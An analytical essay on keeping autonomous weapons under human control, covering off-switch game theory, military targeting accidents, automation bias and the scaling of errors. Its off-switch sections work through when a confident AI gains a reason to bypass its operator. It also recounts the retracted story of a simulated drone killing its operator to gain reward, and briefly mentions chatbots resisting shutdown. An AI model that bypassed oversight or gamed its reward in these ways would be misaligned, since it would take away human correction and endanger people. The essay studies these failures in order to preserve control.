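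Jamming can block a command to stop, and cryptography can't prevent that. An army could design the weapon to attack only while it receives a signed "continue" signal every few seconds. But then an enemy could stop the weapon by jamming the signal, because the weapon can't tell whether its operators stopped sending it or a jammer blocked it.

The same arithmetic applies when a drone loses contact with its commander. If the commander wants the attack to stop in only 1 in 100 of these cases, a drone with the original values of 100 and 10 does better to carry on. Over a town, a needed stop might save 10,000 while an unnecessary one still loses 10. The drone then does better to stop if the commander wants it to in more than 1 in 1,001 cases. A sensible army might therefore program the same drone to carry on after losing contact over an empty battlefield but to stop near a town.

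### The off-switch game

In each of these cases, the weapon is hard to switch off because it is out of reach, acts too fast or is designed to ignore unverified orders, not because its software aims to stay on. More advanced software could create a different problem. If a system has a goal and can predict that being switched off would prevent it from achieving that goal, disabling the switch becomes a useful step towards it.

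Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for conditions under which a robot would not disable its off switch. The robot's purpose is to do what is best for a particular person, but it is unsure whether the action it is considering would be good for her. The action's value to her is *U*, which may be positive or negative, and shutdown has a value of zero. The robot can bypass the switch and act at once, shut itself down, or tell her its plan and wait for her to allow it or press the switch.

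Acting at once is worth E[*U*], the average of *U* over everything the robot considers possible, and shutting down is worth 0. If the robot waits and the human judges correctly, she allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Waiting is then worth E[max(*U*, 0)], where max(*U*, 0) is the larger of *U* and 0. Since max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* or 0, waiting is never worse than acting at once or shutting down. If the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both.

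Suppose a drone finds a vehicle that has an 80 percent chance of being a missile launcher and a 20 percent chance of being a bus. Destroying a launcher is worth 10, and destroying a bus is worth −30. Attacking at once is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. Waiting for a person who always judges correctly is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because she stops every attack on a bus. The table compares this case with one in which the chance of a launcher is 99 percent.

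| Choice | Drone is 80% sure | Drone is 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Attack at once | 2 | 9.6 |
| Shut down | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a person who is always right | 8 | 9.9 |
| Wait for a person who is wrong 10% of the time | 6.6 | 8.9 |
| Wait for a person who is always right, over a link that works half the time | 4 | 5 |

In the last row, the drone doesn't attack if it gets no answer. The less certain drone does best to wait in every case shown, and would still do so if the operator were wrong 40 percent of the time. The more certain drone does better to attack at once if she is wrong more than about 3 percent of the time, or if the link works less than 97 percent of the time. So a confident weapon with this design would have a reason to bypass its operator under heavy jamming, even though its only goal was to serve her.

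Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the confident robot to a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to nursery school, where an off switch within the child's reach would be a bad idea. In a more general version, the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and π is the chance that the person allows the action, given its value. The advantage of waiting over the next best choice is then

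σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′ measures how quickly she becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises, and P(correction) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty makes waiting more attractive. If her decisions don't depend on the action's value, π′ is zero and waiting has no advantage. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human mistakes, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

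A designer can't make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. In a weapon, though, overconfidence is more dangerous than too much uncertainty. If faulty image recognition makes the drone 99 percent sure when it should be only 80 percent sure, its best move in the game will appear to be bypassing a person who makes occasional mistakes, when it should have waited for her.

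### When the person knows less than the machine

The result also relies on the person knowing everything the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption and found that a robot may do best to act without giving even a perfectly rational person the chance to switch it off.

In one example, an assistant has some code to delete files from a woman's computer. Only she knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

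| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, which gives an average result of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So the assistant serves her better by sometimes acting without giving her a chance to refuse.

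A drone and its commander could easily be in the same position. The drone's camera may show a launcher preparing to fire while the commander has just heard that a ceasefire is about to begin. Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the person more information gives the machine a reason to defer less. If either side could tell the other everything it has observed, the better-informed side could make the decision and the problem would disappear, but jamming prevents this.

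Other assumptions may fail too. Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an AI might not value learning, or that deferring to people might not guarantee that it learns what they actually want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn from that source, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that whether a machine defers depends on how good its estimates are and what other information it can get.

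The game also leaves out the possibility that, in a war, the enemy may press the switch. If the enemy stops attacks because they would succeed, π′ is negative and waiting is worse than the alternatives. The robot could defer safely only if it could verify who was giving the order, so even a well-designed robot would need the signatures described above.

The drones now known to be in service don't reason this way. A guidance module that matches patches of video from frame to frame doesn't predict what would happen if someone switched it off. Some chatbots have resisted shutdown in tests, but nobody has shown an autonomous weapon doing so.

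### The drone that supposedly killed its operator

In 2023 many people thought that an autonomous drone had killed its operator in a US Air Force simulation. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing for the Air Force, had described the simulation at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's account, quoted in Willison (2023), the drone's task was to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, while a human made the final decision on each attack. Training had rewarded the drone for destroying the sites, so it treated each refusal as an obstacle and killed the operator. Hamilton said that when the trainers penalised this, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

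The society soon corrected its account. According to PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all*, Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. He also said the Air Force had never run such an experiment and wouldn't need to run one to see that the outcome was plausible. The story is therefore not evidence of how any real or simulated drone has behaved.

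A thought experiment shows what can happen in the off-switch game when a machine is certain of the wrong goal. A drone gets a point for each site it destroys. It finds 100 sites, but its operator refuses permission to attack 20 of them. The drone scores 80 if it obeys and 100 if it gets rid of the operator. If the trainers instead award points only for attacks the operator has approved, killing her would stop the drone from earning more. That removes this motive for killing her, though the drone could still gain by misleading her into approving more attacks.

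Researchers have also tried to keep interruptions from affecting what a machine learns. *The Veto Variable* describes work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, who showed that some learning algorithms can be made safe in this way, so that repeated interruptions don't teach the machine to avoid them. But the guarantee covers only certain algorithms, and only in the long run, so it offers little assurance about a drone that an army has trained for a few months and then sent to war.

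### Limits that work without a link

The most dependable remedies work even if no one can reach the weapon after launch. Before launch, the operator can set a time after which the weapon must stop attacking and an area it must stay inside.

A time limit is useful because it also limits how far a weapon can travel. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour for 30 minutes could be anywhere within 50 kilometres of its launch point, an area of about 7,900 square kilometres. If it has to stop after three minutes, a tenth of the time, it can be at most five kilometres away, and the area shrinks a hundredfold to about 79 square kilometres. A time limit also needs only a clock, whereas a drone that has to stay inside a boundary must track its position, and the enemy may be jamming or faking its satellite navigation signals.

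*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that a physical weapon that has escaped human control still needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance, so it can do only limited damage before these run out. This is convincing for a quadcopter with 20 minutes of battery life, although even that could be long enough for a large fleet to carry out a massacre. It is less convincing for a sentry gun on mains power or an underwater drone that can lie on the seabed for months.

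A drone that flies home when it loses its link saves an expensive aircraft, but the software can fail, as the Fire Scout's did. An enemy can also jam the link to send every drone home, or follow one to its base. In December 2011 Iran displayed an American RQ-170 spy drone. An Iranian engineer claimed that his colleagues had jammed its link, which made it fly home, and then faked its satellite navigation signals so that it landed in Iran instead. American officials blamed a malfunction, and the engineer's claim remains unproven.

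Self-destruction suits cheap drones better, and armies also want it because it keeps the electronics out of enemy hands. But the explosion or wreckage may hit people below. In 2009 an out-of-control Shadow drone crashed into a political party's offices in Mosul, Iraq, though nobody was hurt. Disarming the warhead and letting the drone fall is usually safer, if the mechanism works.

U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon that can't finish its attack within the intended time and area to end the attack or request operator input. If jamming has cut the link to the operator, the weapon has to stop when it reaches those limits. Until then, it may attack without a link.

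The directive doesn't set a maximum time or area for a weapon's operation. A commander who intended a weapon to search for targets across a province for two days could satisfy this rule, though perhaps not the laws of war. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive applies to weapons, also require the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. For a weapon that will be out of contact, engineers can provide this ability only by enabling the weapon to detect its own unintended behaviour, which is much harder than adding a timer.

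Some soldiers and engineers dislike such restrictions. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) says it seems paradoxical to deploy autonomous systems and then restrict them to meet requirements for human control. That may be a fair objection to requiring a constant radio link, which removes much of the reason for autonomy, but it is a weaker objection to a timer. If the search should take ten minutes, a fifteen-minute limit hinders the attacker very little.

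### What the mine rules required

States have already agreed on rules for weapons that nobody can call back. A naval contact mine explodes when any ship touches it, even after the war is over. The Hague Convention of 1907 prohibited unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control. Anchored mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose, and torpedoes if they missed. The convention set no maximum failure rate, so a navy could claim to comply with a mechanism that often didn't work.

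In 1996 the CCW's members agreed on much more precise rules for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it, for instance when its battery runs down. With both mechanisms, no more than 1 in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. The following year, most states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines altogether.

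A month would be too long for most drones, but the combination of a deadline, a backup and a maximum failure rate would suit autonomous weapons well. If a drone's timer fails to disarm the warhead 10 percent of the time, and a separate backup fails 1 percent of the time, both fail in only 1 in 1,000 drones, provided the failures are independent. If the same computer runs both mechanisms, one software fault could disable both, so the backup should be physical, such as a fuse that can't fire once its own small battery is dead.

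Directive 3000.09 requires a senior official to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it doesn't specify numbers as the mine rules do. Proving that a weapon met a numerical threshold would be expensive. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 drones will fail to disarm, testers would need about 3,000 consecutive trials without a failure, and a change to the mechanism's control software could require them to start again.

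## Does a human supervisor prevent wrongful killing?

A timer can stop a weapon from attacking for too long, but it can't stop the weapon from hitting a bus in the first minute. To prevent that, armies mostly rely on a person who has to approve each attack or can veto it. How much this person helps depends on how many of the software's mistakes he or she catches:

wrongful attacks = wrong targets proposed × share of them that the supervisor lets through

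Suppose the software proposes 100 targets and 10 of them are wrong. A supervisor who catches eight of the errors leaves two wrongful attacks, while one who approves everything leaves ten. In either case, the army can truthfully claim that it had a human in the loop.

### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor needs enough time to look at each target, and information that doesn't come from the software. If the software has mistaken a tractor for a tank and the screen shows only a red square marked "tank", an extra hour won't help. Supervisors also have to understand how the system fails, so that if they know it confuses tractors with tanks from directly above, they can check those cases more carefully. They also need the authority to reject a target. An officer whose commander demands fifty targets a day, or who has to justify refusals but not approvals, will probably let more mistakes through.

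The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Two years later, Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz proposed a fairly precise version of the standard. Under their version, people must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful. The weapon must also be designed and tested, and its operators trained, so that they can control it effectively.

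There is no agreement on how much time or information is enough. On a strict reading, the standard would rule out the Phalanx gun, whose crew may have only seconds to react to a missile. Supporters can avoid this by counting earlier decisions as control, since a captain chooses when to switch the gun to automatic and knows roughly what else is flying nearby. But the longer a weapon searches and the larger the area it covers, the less the person who switched it on can know about what it will hit.

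The United States prefers Directive 3000.09's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". In a 2018 paper for the CCW, American diplomats argued that an operator could control every part of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgment, if he only pressed a button whenever the machine recommended a strike. They also argued that a missile that steers itself may carry out a commander's decision more faithfully than one a soldier steers by hand. In the American view, the right amount of human involvement varies with the weapon and the battle, so a fixed rule would be wrong in many cases.

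The point about the button is sound, as several of the cases below illustrate. The weakness is the word "appropriate", which sets no minimum and lets each government decide what it means. According to the Bloomberg article republished by NDTV, the American wording falls far short of what campaigners for meaningful human control want.

### The Patriot and the *Vincennes*

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to Kuwait, killing both men on board. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Its computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the jet hadn't responded to the electronic signal that prompts an aircraft to identify itself.

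British investigators found that the computer's description of such a missile was too broad, because it covered types from around the world and not just those Iraq might have had. The crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little time spent on recognising false alarms. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew therefore had the authority to hold fire but little time, information or understanding. If they had waited, the jet would probably have changed course and the computer would have reclassified it.

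Ten days later, another battery shot down a US Navy Hornet and killed its pilot. Scharre explains in *Army of None* that the radar had shown a ballistic missile that didn't exist. A commander ordered the battery to ready its launchers, and the system, which was in automatic mode, fired without anyone having given an order to shoot. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an organisational habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings.

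The crews also faced a problem that better training would only partly have solved, because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, while the Patriots faced nine ballistic missiles. If a computer mistook one flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would raise 41 false alarms, or more than four for every real missile. A crew that trusted every alarm would mostly fire at friendly aircraft, even though the computer was right about 99.9 percent of them.

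The case of the USS *Vincennes* is nearly the reverse. On 3 July 1988, while the American cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, its captain ordered the crew to shoot down what he thought was an attacking F-14 fighter. It was Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that had taken off about seven minutes earlier, and all 290 people on board died. The ship's combat system, Aegis, had recorded the plane climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but sailors reported that it was descending towards them and sending a military code.

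Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that Aegis correctly identified the plane as an airliner and the crew rejected this. That seems to go beyond the Navy's investigation, which found that the recorded data were accurate, not that the system had identified an airliner and the crew had overruled it. Either way, people misread good data because they expected an attack. The case shows that a supervisor can add errors as well as remove them. An automatic system with the same data might have held its fire, but that would have depended on its rules, because the airliner was flying towards a warship and didn't answer the ship's warnings.

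### Twenty seconds per target

The most serious allegation that human supervision has become a formality concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly proposes people as targets. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its partner Local Call published accounts from six unnamed intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender scored people in Gaza on how closely they resembled known militants, and at one point marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. Early in the war, officers checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found the system was right about 90 percent of the time. The six said the army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining why it had picked each person.

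One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. Someone working at that pace would approve 1,440 targets in an eight-hour shift, and at the reported 10% error rate, 144 of them would be mistakes. Checking for a man's voice would catch hardly any of these, because it only reveals an error when the system has marked a woman. It would miss a male police officer or aid worker who was marked because he had the same name as a militant or used a militant's old phone.

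The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers may attack, and said that analysts must independently check that each target is lawful. Both accounts could be partly true, because the army described its rules and the officers described what they did. The six officers are anonymous, but they took part in what they described. The army has not let outsiders check its account.

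Kahn and colleagues think early reports that decisions took only seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they attribute Lavender's use to the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, the officers at the screens weren't careless. Their superiors had decided in advance how many mistakes to tolerate, and a supervisor working under such a rule has little authority to refuse. In that case, Lavender's users didn't show automation bias, but the people wrongly on the list were in just as much danger.

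### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, while Iranian state media put the toll at 182. The attack is a test of whether people catch mistakes when software helps them choose targets very quickly. It was not an attack by an autonomous weapon, because people choose where a Tomahawk flies.

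The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images taken years before the strike showed new walls, separate entrances and a playground. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, an American analyst noticed some of these changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as military.

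The Pentagon hasn't published its investigation, so the known findings come from officials who spoke to reporters. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, an October Bloomberg article carried by The Straits Times, reports that investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon said only that the inquiry was continuing.

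The AI was mainly the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, and suggested which unit should strike a target and with which weapons. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which 20 people using Maven matched the work of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. A team that small has far fewer people who might remember that a building has become a school.

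The officials complained that some staff at Central Command, which ran the war, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that nothing shows its software was at fault. Both could be right, since the software may have worked as Palantir designed it while its users relied on a check it didn't perform.

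CNN's sources describe a different failure. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays their claim that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for the sake of "expediency". So some staff may have trusted the absence of a warning, while others disregarded the warnings they had out of haste rather than too much trust in the machine. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Planners had prepared many of those targets beforehand and different teams worked in parallel, so staff had more than 86 seconds for the school. But the officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for final checks, and that the Pentagon had cut the staff who work on protecting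 civilians.

In March, before these details came out, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology and looked like an ordinary human mistake. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quoted sources who agreed. The later reports don't really contradict them, since people made the database error and failed to correct it. No available evidence shows that AI picked the school by itself. AI most likely contributed by letting a small staff approve targets faster than they could check them, and by making some of them feel that the checking had been done.

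A UN fact-finding mission judged the conduct more harshly in September. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, it concluded that the Americans had failed to properly verify the intelligence they acted on, which placed a senior Iranian commander at the site, and had been reckless about the risk of hitting civilians.

Better software might have saved the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts hope automatic comparison with public sources such as Google Maps would flag such errors for human review. Since the strike, Palantir has built tools that look for inconsistencies human reviewers may have missed. But if staff did ignore the alerts they already had, more alerts will help only if someone has the time and authority to act on them.

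### Do people trust the machine too much?

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task. They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, each participant had ten attempts, with either seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, a teammate then offered an opinion, and the participant could change their answer. The teammate was either an AI or a human analyst, and either well tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

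Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. In the statistical model, the chance of switching to follow the AI was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Trust in AI seems to grow as people first become familiar with it, then decline as they learn more.

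However, switching wasn't always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. The average participant got only about half of the practice rounds right, as guessing would, so taking advice was often sensible.

Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin measured mistakes more directly in May 2025, when they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had also been to university. The table covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer for themselves.

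| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 45.1% | 44.4% |

These percentages include rounds in which the AI gave good advice. When the advice was bad, civilians followed it about 18 percent of the time and cadets about 8 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when their adviser was well tested, while testing made little difference to the civilians.

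The bottom row, which Kahn and colleagues treat as a sign of excessive distrust, is harder to interpret. The number of rounds is about what we would expect if they had counted every easy round with AI advice, even those where the participant and the AI already agreed. If so, a participant who was right from the start and sensibly kept their answer would count as distrustful.

The result for wrong advice is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training was the cause, because West Point selects its students and the civilians took the survey three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets had seconds per aircraft, but they faced ten aircraft, not 1,000, and no commander was waiting for an answer. The experiment also didn't test the failure that officials described at Minab, where people did nothing because no warning appeared.

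Earlier research suggests the problem gets worse as the software improves. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. That is understandable, since someone who has seen the machine be right 500 times in a row has little reason to check its next answer.

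Better software may still reduce wrongful killing, even if it makes supervisors complacent. Suppose 10 percent of a system's proposed attacks are wrong and its supervisor catches 80 percent of those mistakes. Then 2 percent of proposals lead to wrongful attacks. If engineers cut the error rate to 1 percent and the supervisor becomes so complacent that she catches only 10 percent of the mistakes, the figure falls to 0.9 percent. The total number of people wrongly killed could still rise if the army then carries out enough additional attacks.

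### Ronald Arkin's case for the machine

If supervisors add so little, a well-designed weapon might do better alone. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since the 2000s that robots could eventually obey the laws of war more reliably than soldiers do.

He starts from how badly people behave in battle. In 2006 US Army researchers surveyed soldiers and Marines serving in Iraq. About one in ten admitted to having mistreated civilians, for instance by needlessly hitting them or destroying their property. Only 47 percent of the soldiers and 38 percent of the Marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect, and many would not have reported a comrade who killed one. Soldiers do such things partly because they are frightened, exhausted or angry about a friend's death.

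A robot has no friends to avenge, and Arkin thinks it matters even more that it has no life to protect. A soldier who sees a man reach into his coat may shoot because waiting could be fatal. A robot could wait until the man draws a gun, or move closer for a better look, because the army would lose only a machine if the man shot first. Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors and to combine information from more sources than a person can under fire. He thinks the crew of the *Vincennes* distorted what they saw to fit what they expected, and that robots wouldn't. And a robot working beside soldiers could record what they do, which might make them behave better.

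Arkin designed software to put this into practice. His "ethical governor" sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the part that fires. It compares each proposal with a list of prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the army's orders, and blocks the attack if it breaks any of them. If the attack passes, the governor estimates the harm to civilians and looks for a weapon or firing position that would reduce it. In one of his simulations, a drone finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery and holds its fire because cemeteries are protected.

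He doesn't claim that today's weapons can do this. He wants robots only for narrow jobs, such as dealing with snipers, and has supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they can match human conduct. But he argues that if they ever did better than soldiers, refusing to use them would mean accepting civilian deaths that an army could have prevented.

This is the best argument for autonomous weapons, and they should be compared with real soldiers, not perfect ones. But much of the advantage comes from having nobody on board rather than from letting the weapon choose its targets. A drone pilot thousands of kilometres away is also out of danger and can wait to see whether the figure draws a gun. Making the drone autonomous removes the pilot's anger, boredom and false expectations, but also the mercy that sometimes leads soldiers to spare people they could lawfully shoot.

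How much the governor restrains a robot also depends on who owns it. An army that can accept losing robots could program them to wait, but one that is short of robots, or cares little about foreign civilians, could program them to shoot first.

A more basic difficulty is that the governor can apply its rules only to the target as the robot has identified it. Rage and fear seem to have played no part in the strike at Minab, where the database listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The governor would have forbidden an attack on a school, but a machine that followed the law and used that database would have approved the strike.

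### How well machines recognise targets

Whether machines would make fewer mistakes therefore depends largely on how well they recognize targets, and public data on this are scarce. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures, first published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. The software has presumably improved since, but nobody has published newer figures. A Ukrainian drone specialist quoted in the same article says automatic targeting still finds less than half of the targets at the front, because soldiers camouflage them.

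These figures don't measure how many civilians such a system would kill. A program could score badly by missing 40 of 100 tanks, which spares enemies, or by labeling 40 tractors as tanks, which may kill farmers. To test Arkin's claim, researchers would need to know how often machines, and soldiers doing the same job, mistake civilians for targets under battlefield conditions. Nobody seems to have published that comparison.

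Software trained on examples fails most often when the battlefield differs from the examples. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program that had learned to spot a missile from a slanting angle. When engineers gave it pictures of several missiles taken from almost directly above, it was right perhaps 25 percent of the time but reported about 90 percent confidence. An analyst shown an unfamiliar angle would probably hesitate and ask for another picture, but the program's high confidence score gave its supervisor no sign that anything was wrong.

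An enemy can deliberately create new conditions. Scharre recounts a test for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which engineers spent six days training a robot to detect approaching Marines. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The robot had learned only what walking people look like, whereas a child would have known from the movement and the giggling that somebody was inside the box.

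Civilians do unexpected things too, such as carrying a pipe on one shoulder or driving a tarpaulin-covered tractor. They cannot know which of these actions the software will misread.

### One fault in a thousand weapons

Even if robots made as many mistakes as soldiers, robots running the same software would tend to make them at the same time. Suppose each of 1,000 soldiers at 1,000 checkpoints has a 1 percent chance of shooting an innocent driver today. About ten drivers die, and more than 20 deaths would be very surprising. Now replace the soldiers with 1,000 robots that run the same software, and suppose there is a 1 percent chance that something about the day, such as snow on the cars, makes the software misread every driver. The average is still ten deaths a day, but nobody dies on 99 days out of 100 and all 1,000 drivers die on the other.

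The robots would probably make no errors in a short trial. After watching them for a month, a supervisor would reasonably relax, and would then have to react to 1,000 errors at once. An enemy who discovered the fault could also trigger it deliberately, as often as he liked, for instance to turn a village against the army that deployed the robots.

One advantage of shared faults is that engineers can repair them everywhere with a single update, which is impossible with 1,000 frightened soldiers. If the attacks are spread over weeks, engineers could correct a robot force after its first wrongful killing faster than an army could retrain its soldiers, but the update would come too late if the attacks all happened within a minute.

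Supervisors can share faults too. If software is wrong about 5 percent of targets and a person working from separate information misses a tenth of those errors, 0.5 percent of the targets are wrongly attacked. If that person consults the same database as the software, the figure stays close to 5 percent, and adding a second and third officer who read the same entry changes it very little. At Minab, an up-to-date photograph would have been a better check than another officer's approval.

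Soldiers also commit wrongful killings together, especially when they share orders and anger. At My Lai in Vietnam in March 1968, an American company killed several hundred unarmed villagers. But a few of the soldiers refused to shoot, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and some of the villagers, had them flown out and reported the killing by radio. In a thousand drones with identical software, none would act as Thompson did unless engineers had managed to build his judgment into the software, in which case every drone would have it.

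## Does the danger grow as the AI becomes more capable?

The Future of Life Institute's explainer warns that the danger grows as AI becomes more intelligent and more autonomous. But a more capable drone would be safer if engineers could build Hugh Thompson's judgment into it. A weapon can also become more intelligent without becoming more autonomous, or the reverse.

### Three things called autonomy

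Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, point out that people use "autonomy" to mean at least three things: which task a machine performs, how much control a person keeps during the task, and how complex the machine is. A landmine and a toaster are both simple machines that work unsupervised once set, so the mine is far more dangerous only because of its task.

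| Machine | Task | Person's part after activation | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster | Browns bread | None | Very low |
| Landmine | Explodes when someone steps on it | None | Very low |
| Phalanx gun in automatic mode | Selects and shoots at missiles | Can stop it | Moderate |
| Drone with terminal guidance | Steers to a target | Picks the target | Moderate |
| Maven Smart System | Suggests targets and weapons | Decides on each attack | High |

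The danger can grow without the AI becoming more capable, and a more capable AI can sometimes reduce it. Suppose a guard post has a camera that recognises people. If the camera only rings a bell, a mistake wakes a soldier. If the army connects the camera to a gun and has a soldier approve each shot, a mistake may kill someone. If the army then lets the gun fire without approval, the danger rises again, even though the software is no more capable. If engineers later improve the software so that it can tell a soldier from a shepherd, the gun still fires without approval but is less likely to shoot a shepherd.

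Armies have long let fairly simple machines decide when to fire. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that can attack by themselves under human supervision. Meanwhile, some of the most capable AI systems are used for tasks such as drafting emails and control no weapons.

In practice, though, the three are linked. Generals will let software choose targets only if they think it chooses well, so better software tends to get bigger tasks and less supervision. The explainer's claim is most plausible here, but it depends on people choosing to use better software this way, and they could choose not to.

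### A more accurate weapon, used more often

Suppose an army makes 100 attacks a week with software that picks the wrong target 5 percent of the time, so five attacks a week are wrongful. Engineers then cut the error rate to 0.5 percent. Because the new version needs far fewer people to check its work, the army now makes 5,000 attacks a week, and 25 of them are wrongful. The number of wrongful attacks has grown fivefold even though each attack is ten times less likely to be a mistake. The total rises whenever the number of attacks grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks, which in this example means above 1,000 attacks a week.

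Whether the new software did harm depends on what the army would have done without it. If the army would have made 5,000 attacks with the old version, 250 would have been wrongful, so the new software prevented 225 wrongful attacks. If a staff shortage would have limited it to 100 attacks, five would have been wrongful, so the new software led to 20 more. The size of the attacks also matters, since 25 small drones may well kill fewer bystanders than five large bombs.

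The example may also understate the new software's error rate. An army that can make 50 times as many attacks will probably run short of obvious targets and turn to doubtful ones, such as a lorry that might be carrying shells or flour. Software that was wrong about 0.5 percent of the tanks could be wrong about a much larger share of the lorries.

Averages also don't show how much damage a fault does before anyone notices it. According to Chin and colleagues, staying in control requires a loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. The loop can fail because information arrives late or there is too little time to react. A drone may report a hit within seconds, but the commander may not learn for days, if ever, that it hit a family.

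Suppose investigators can properly examine 20 randomly chosen attacks a week. On average, they have to examine 20 attacks to find a wrongful one with the old software and 200 with the new software, so the search takes ten weeks instead of one.

| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per week | 100 | 5,000 |
| Wrongful attacks per week | 5 | 25 |
| Average wait until investigators find one | 1 week | 10 weeks |
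| Wrongful attacks by then | 5 | 250 |

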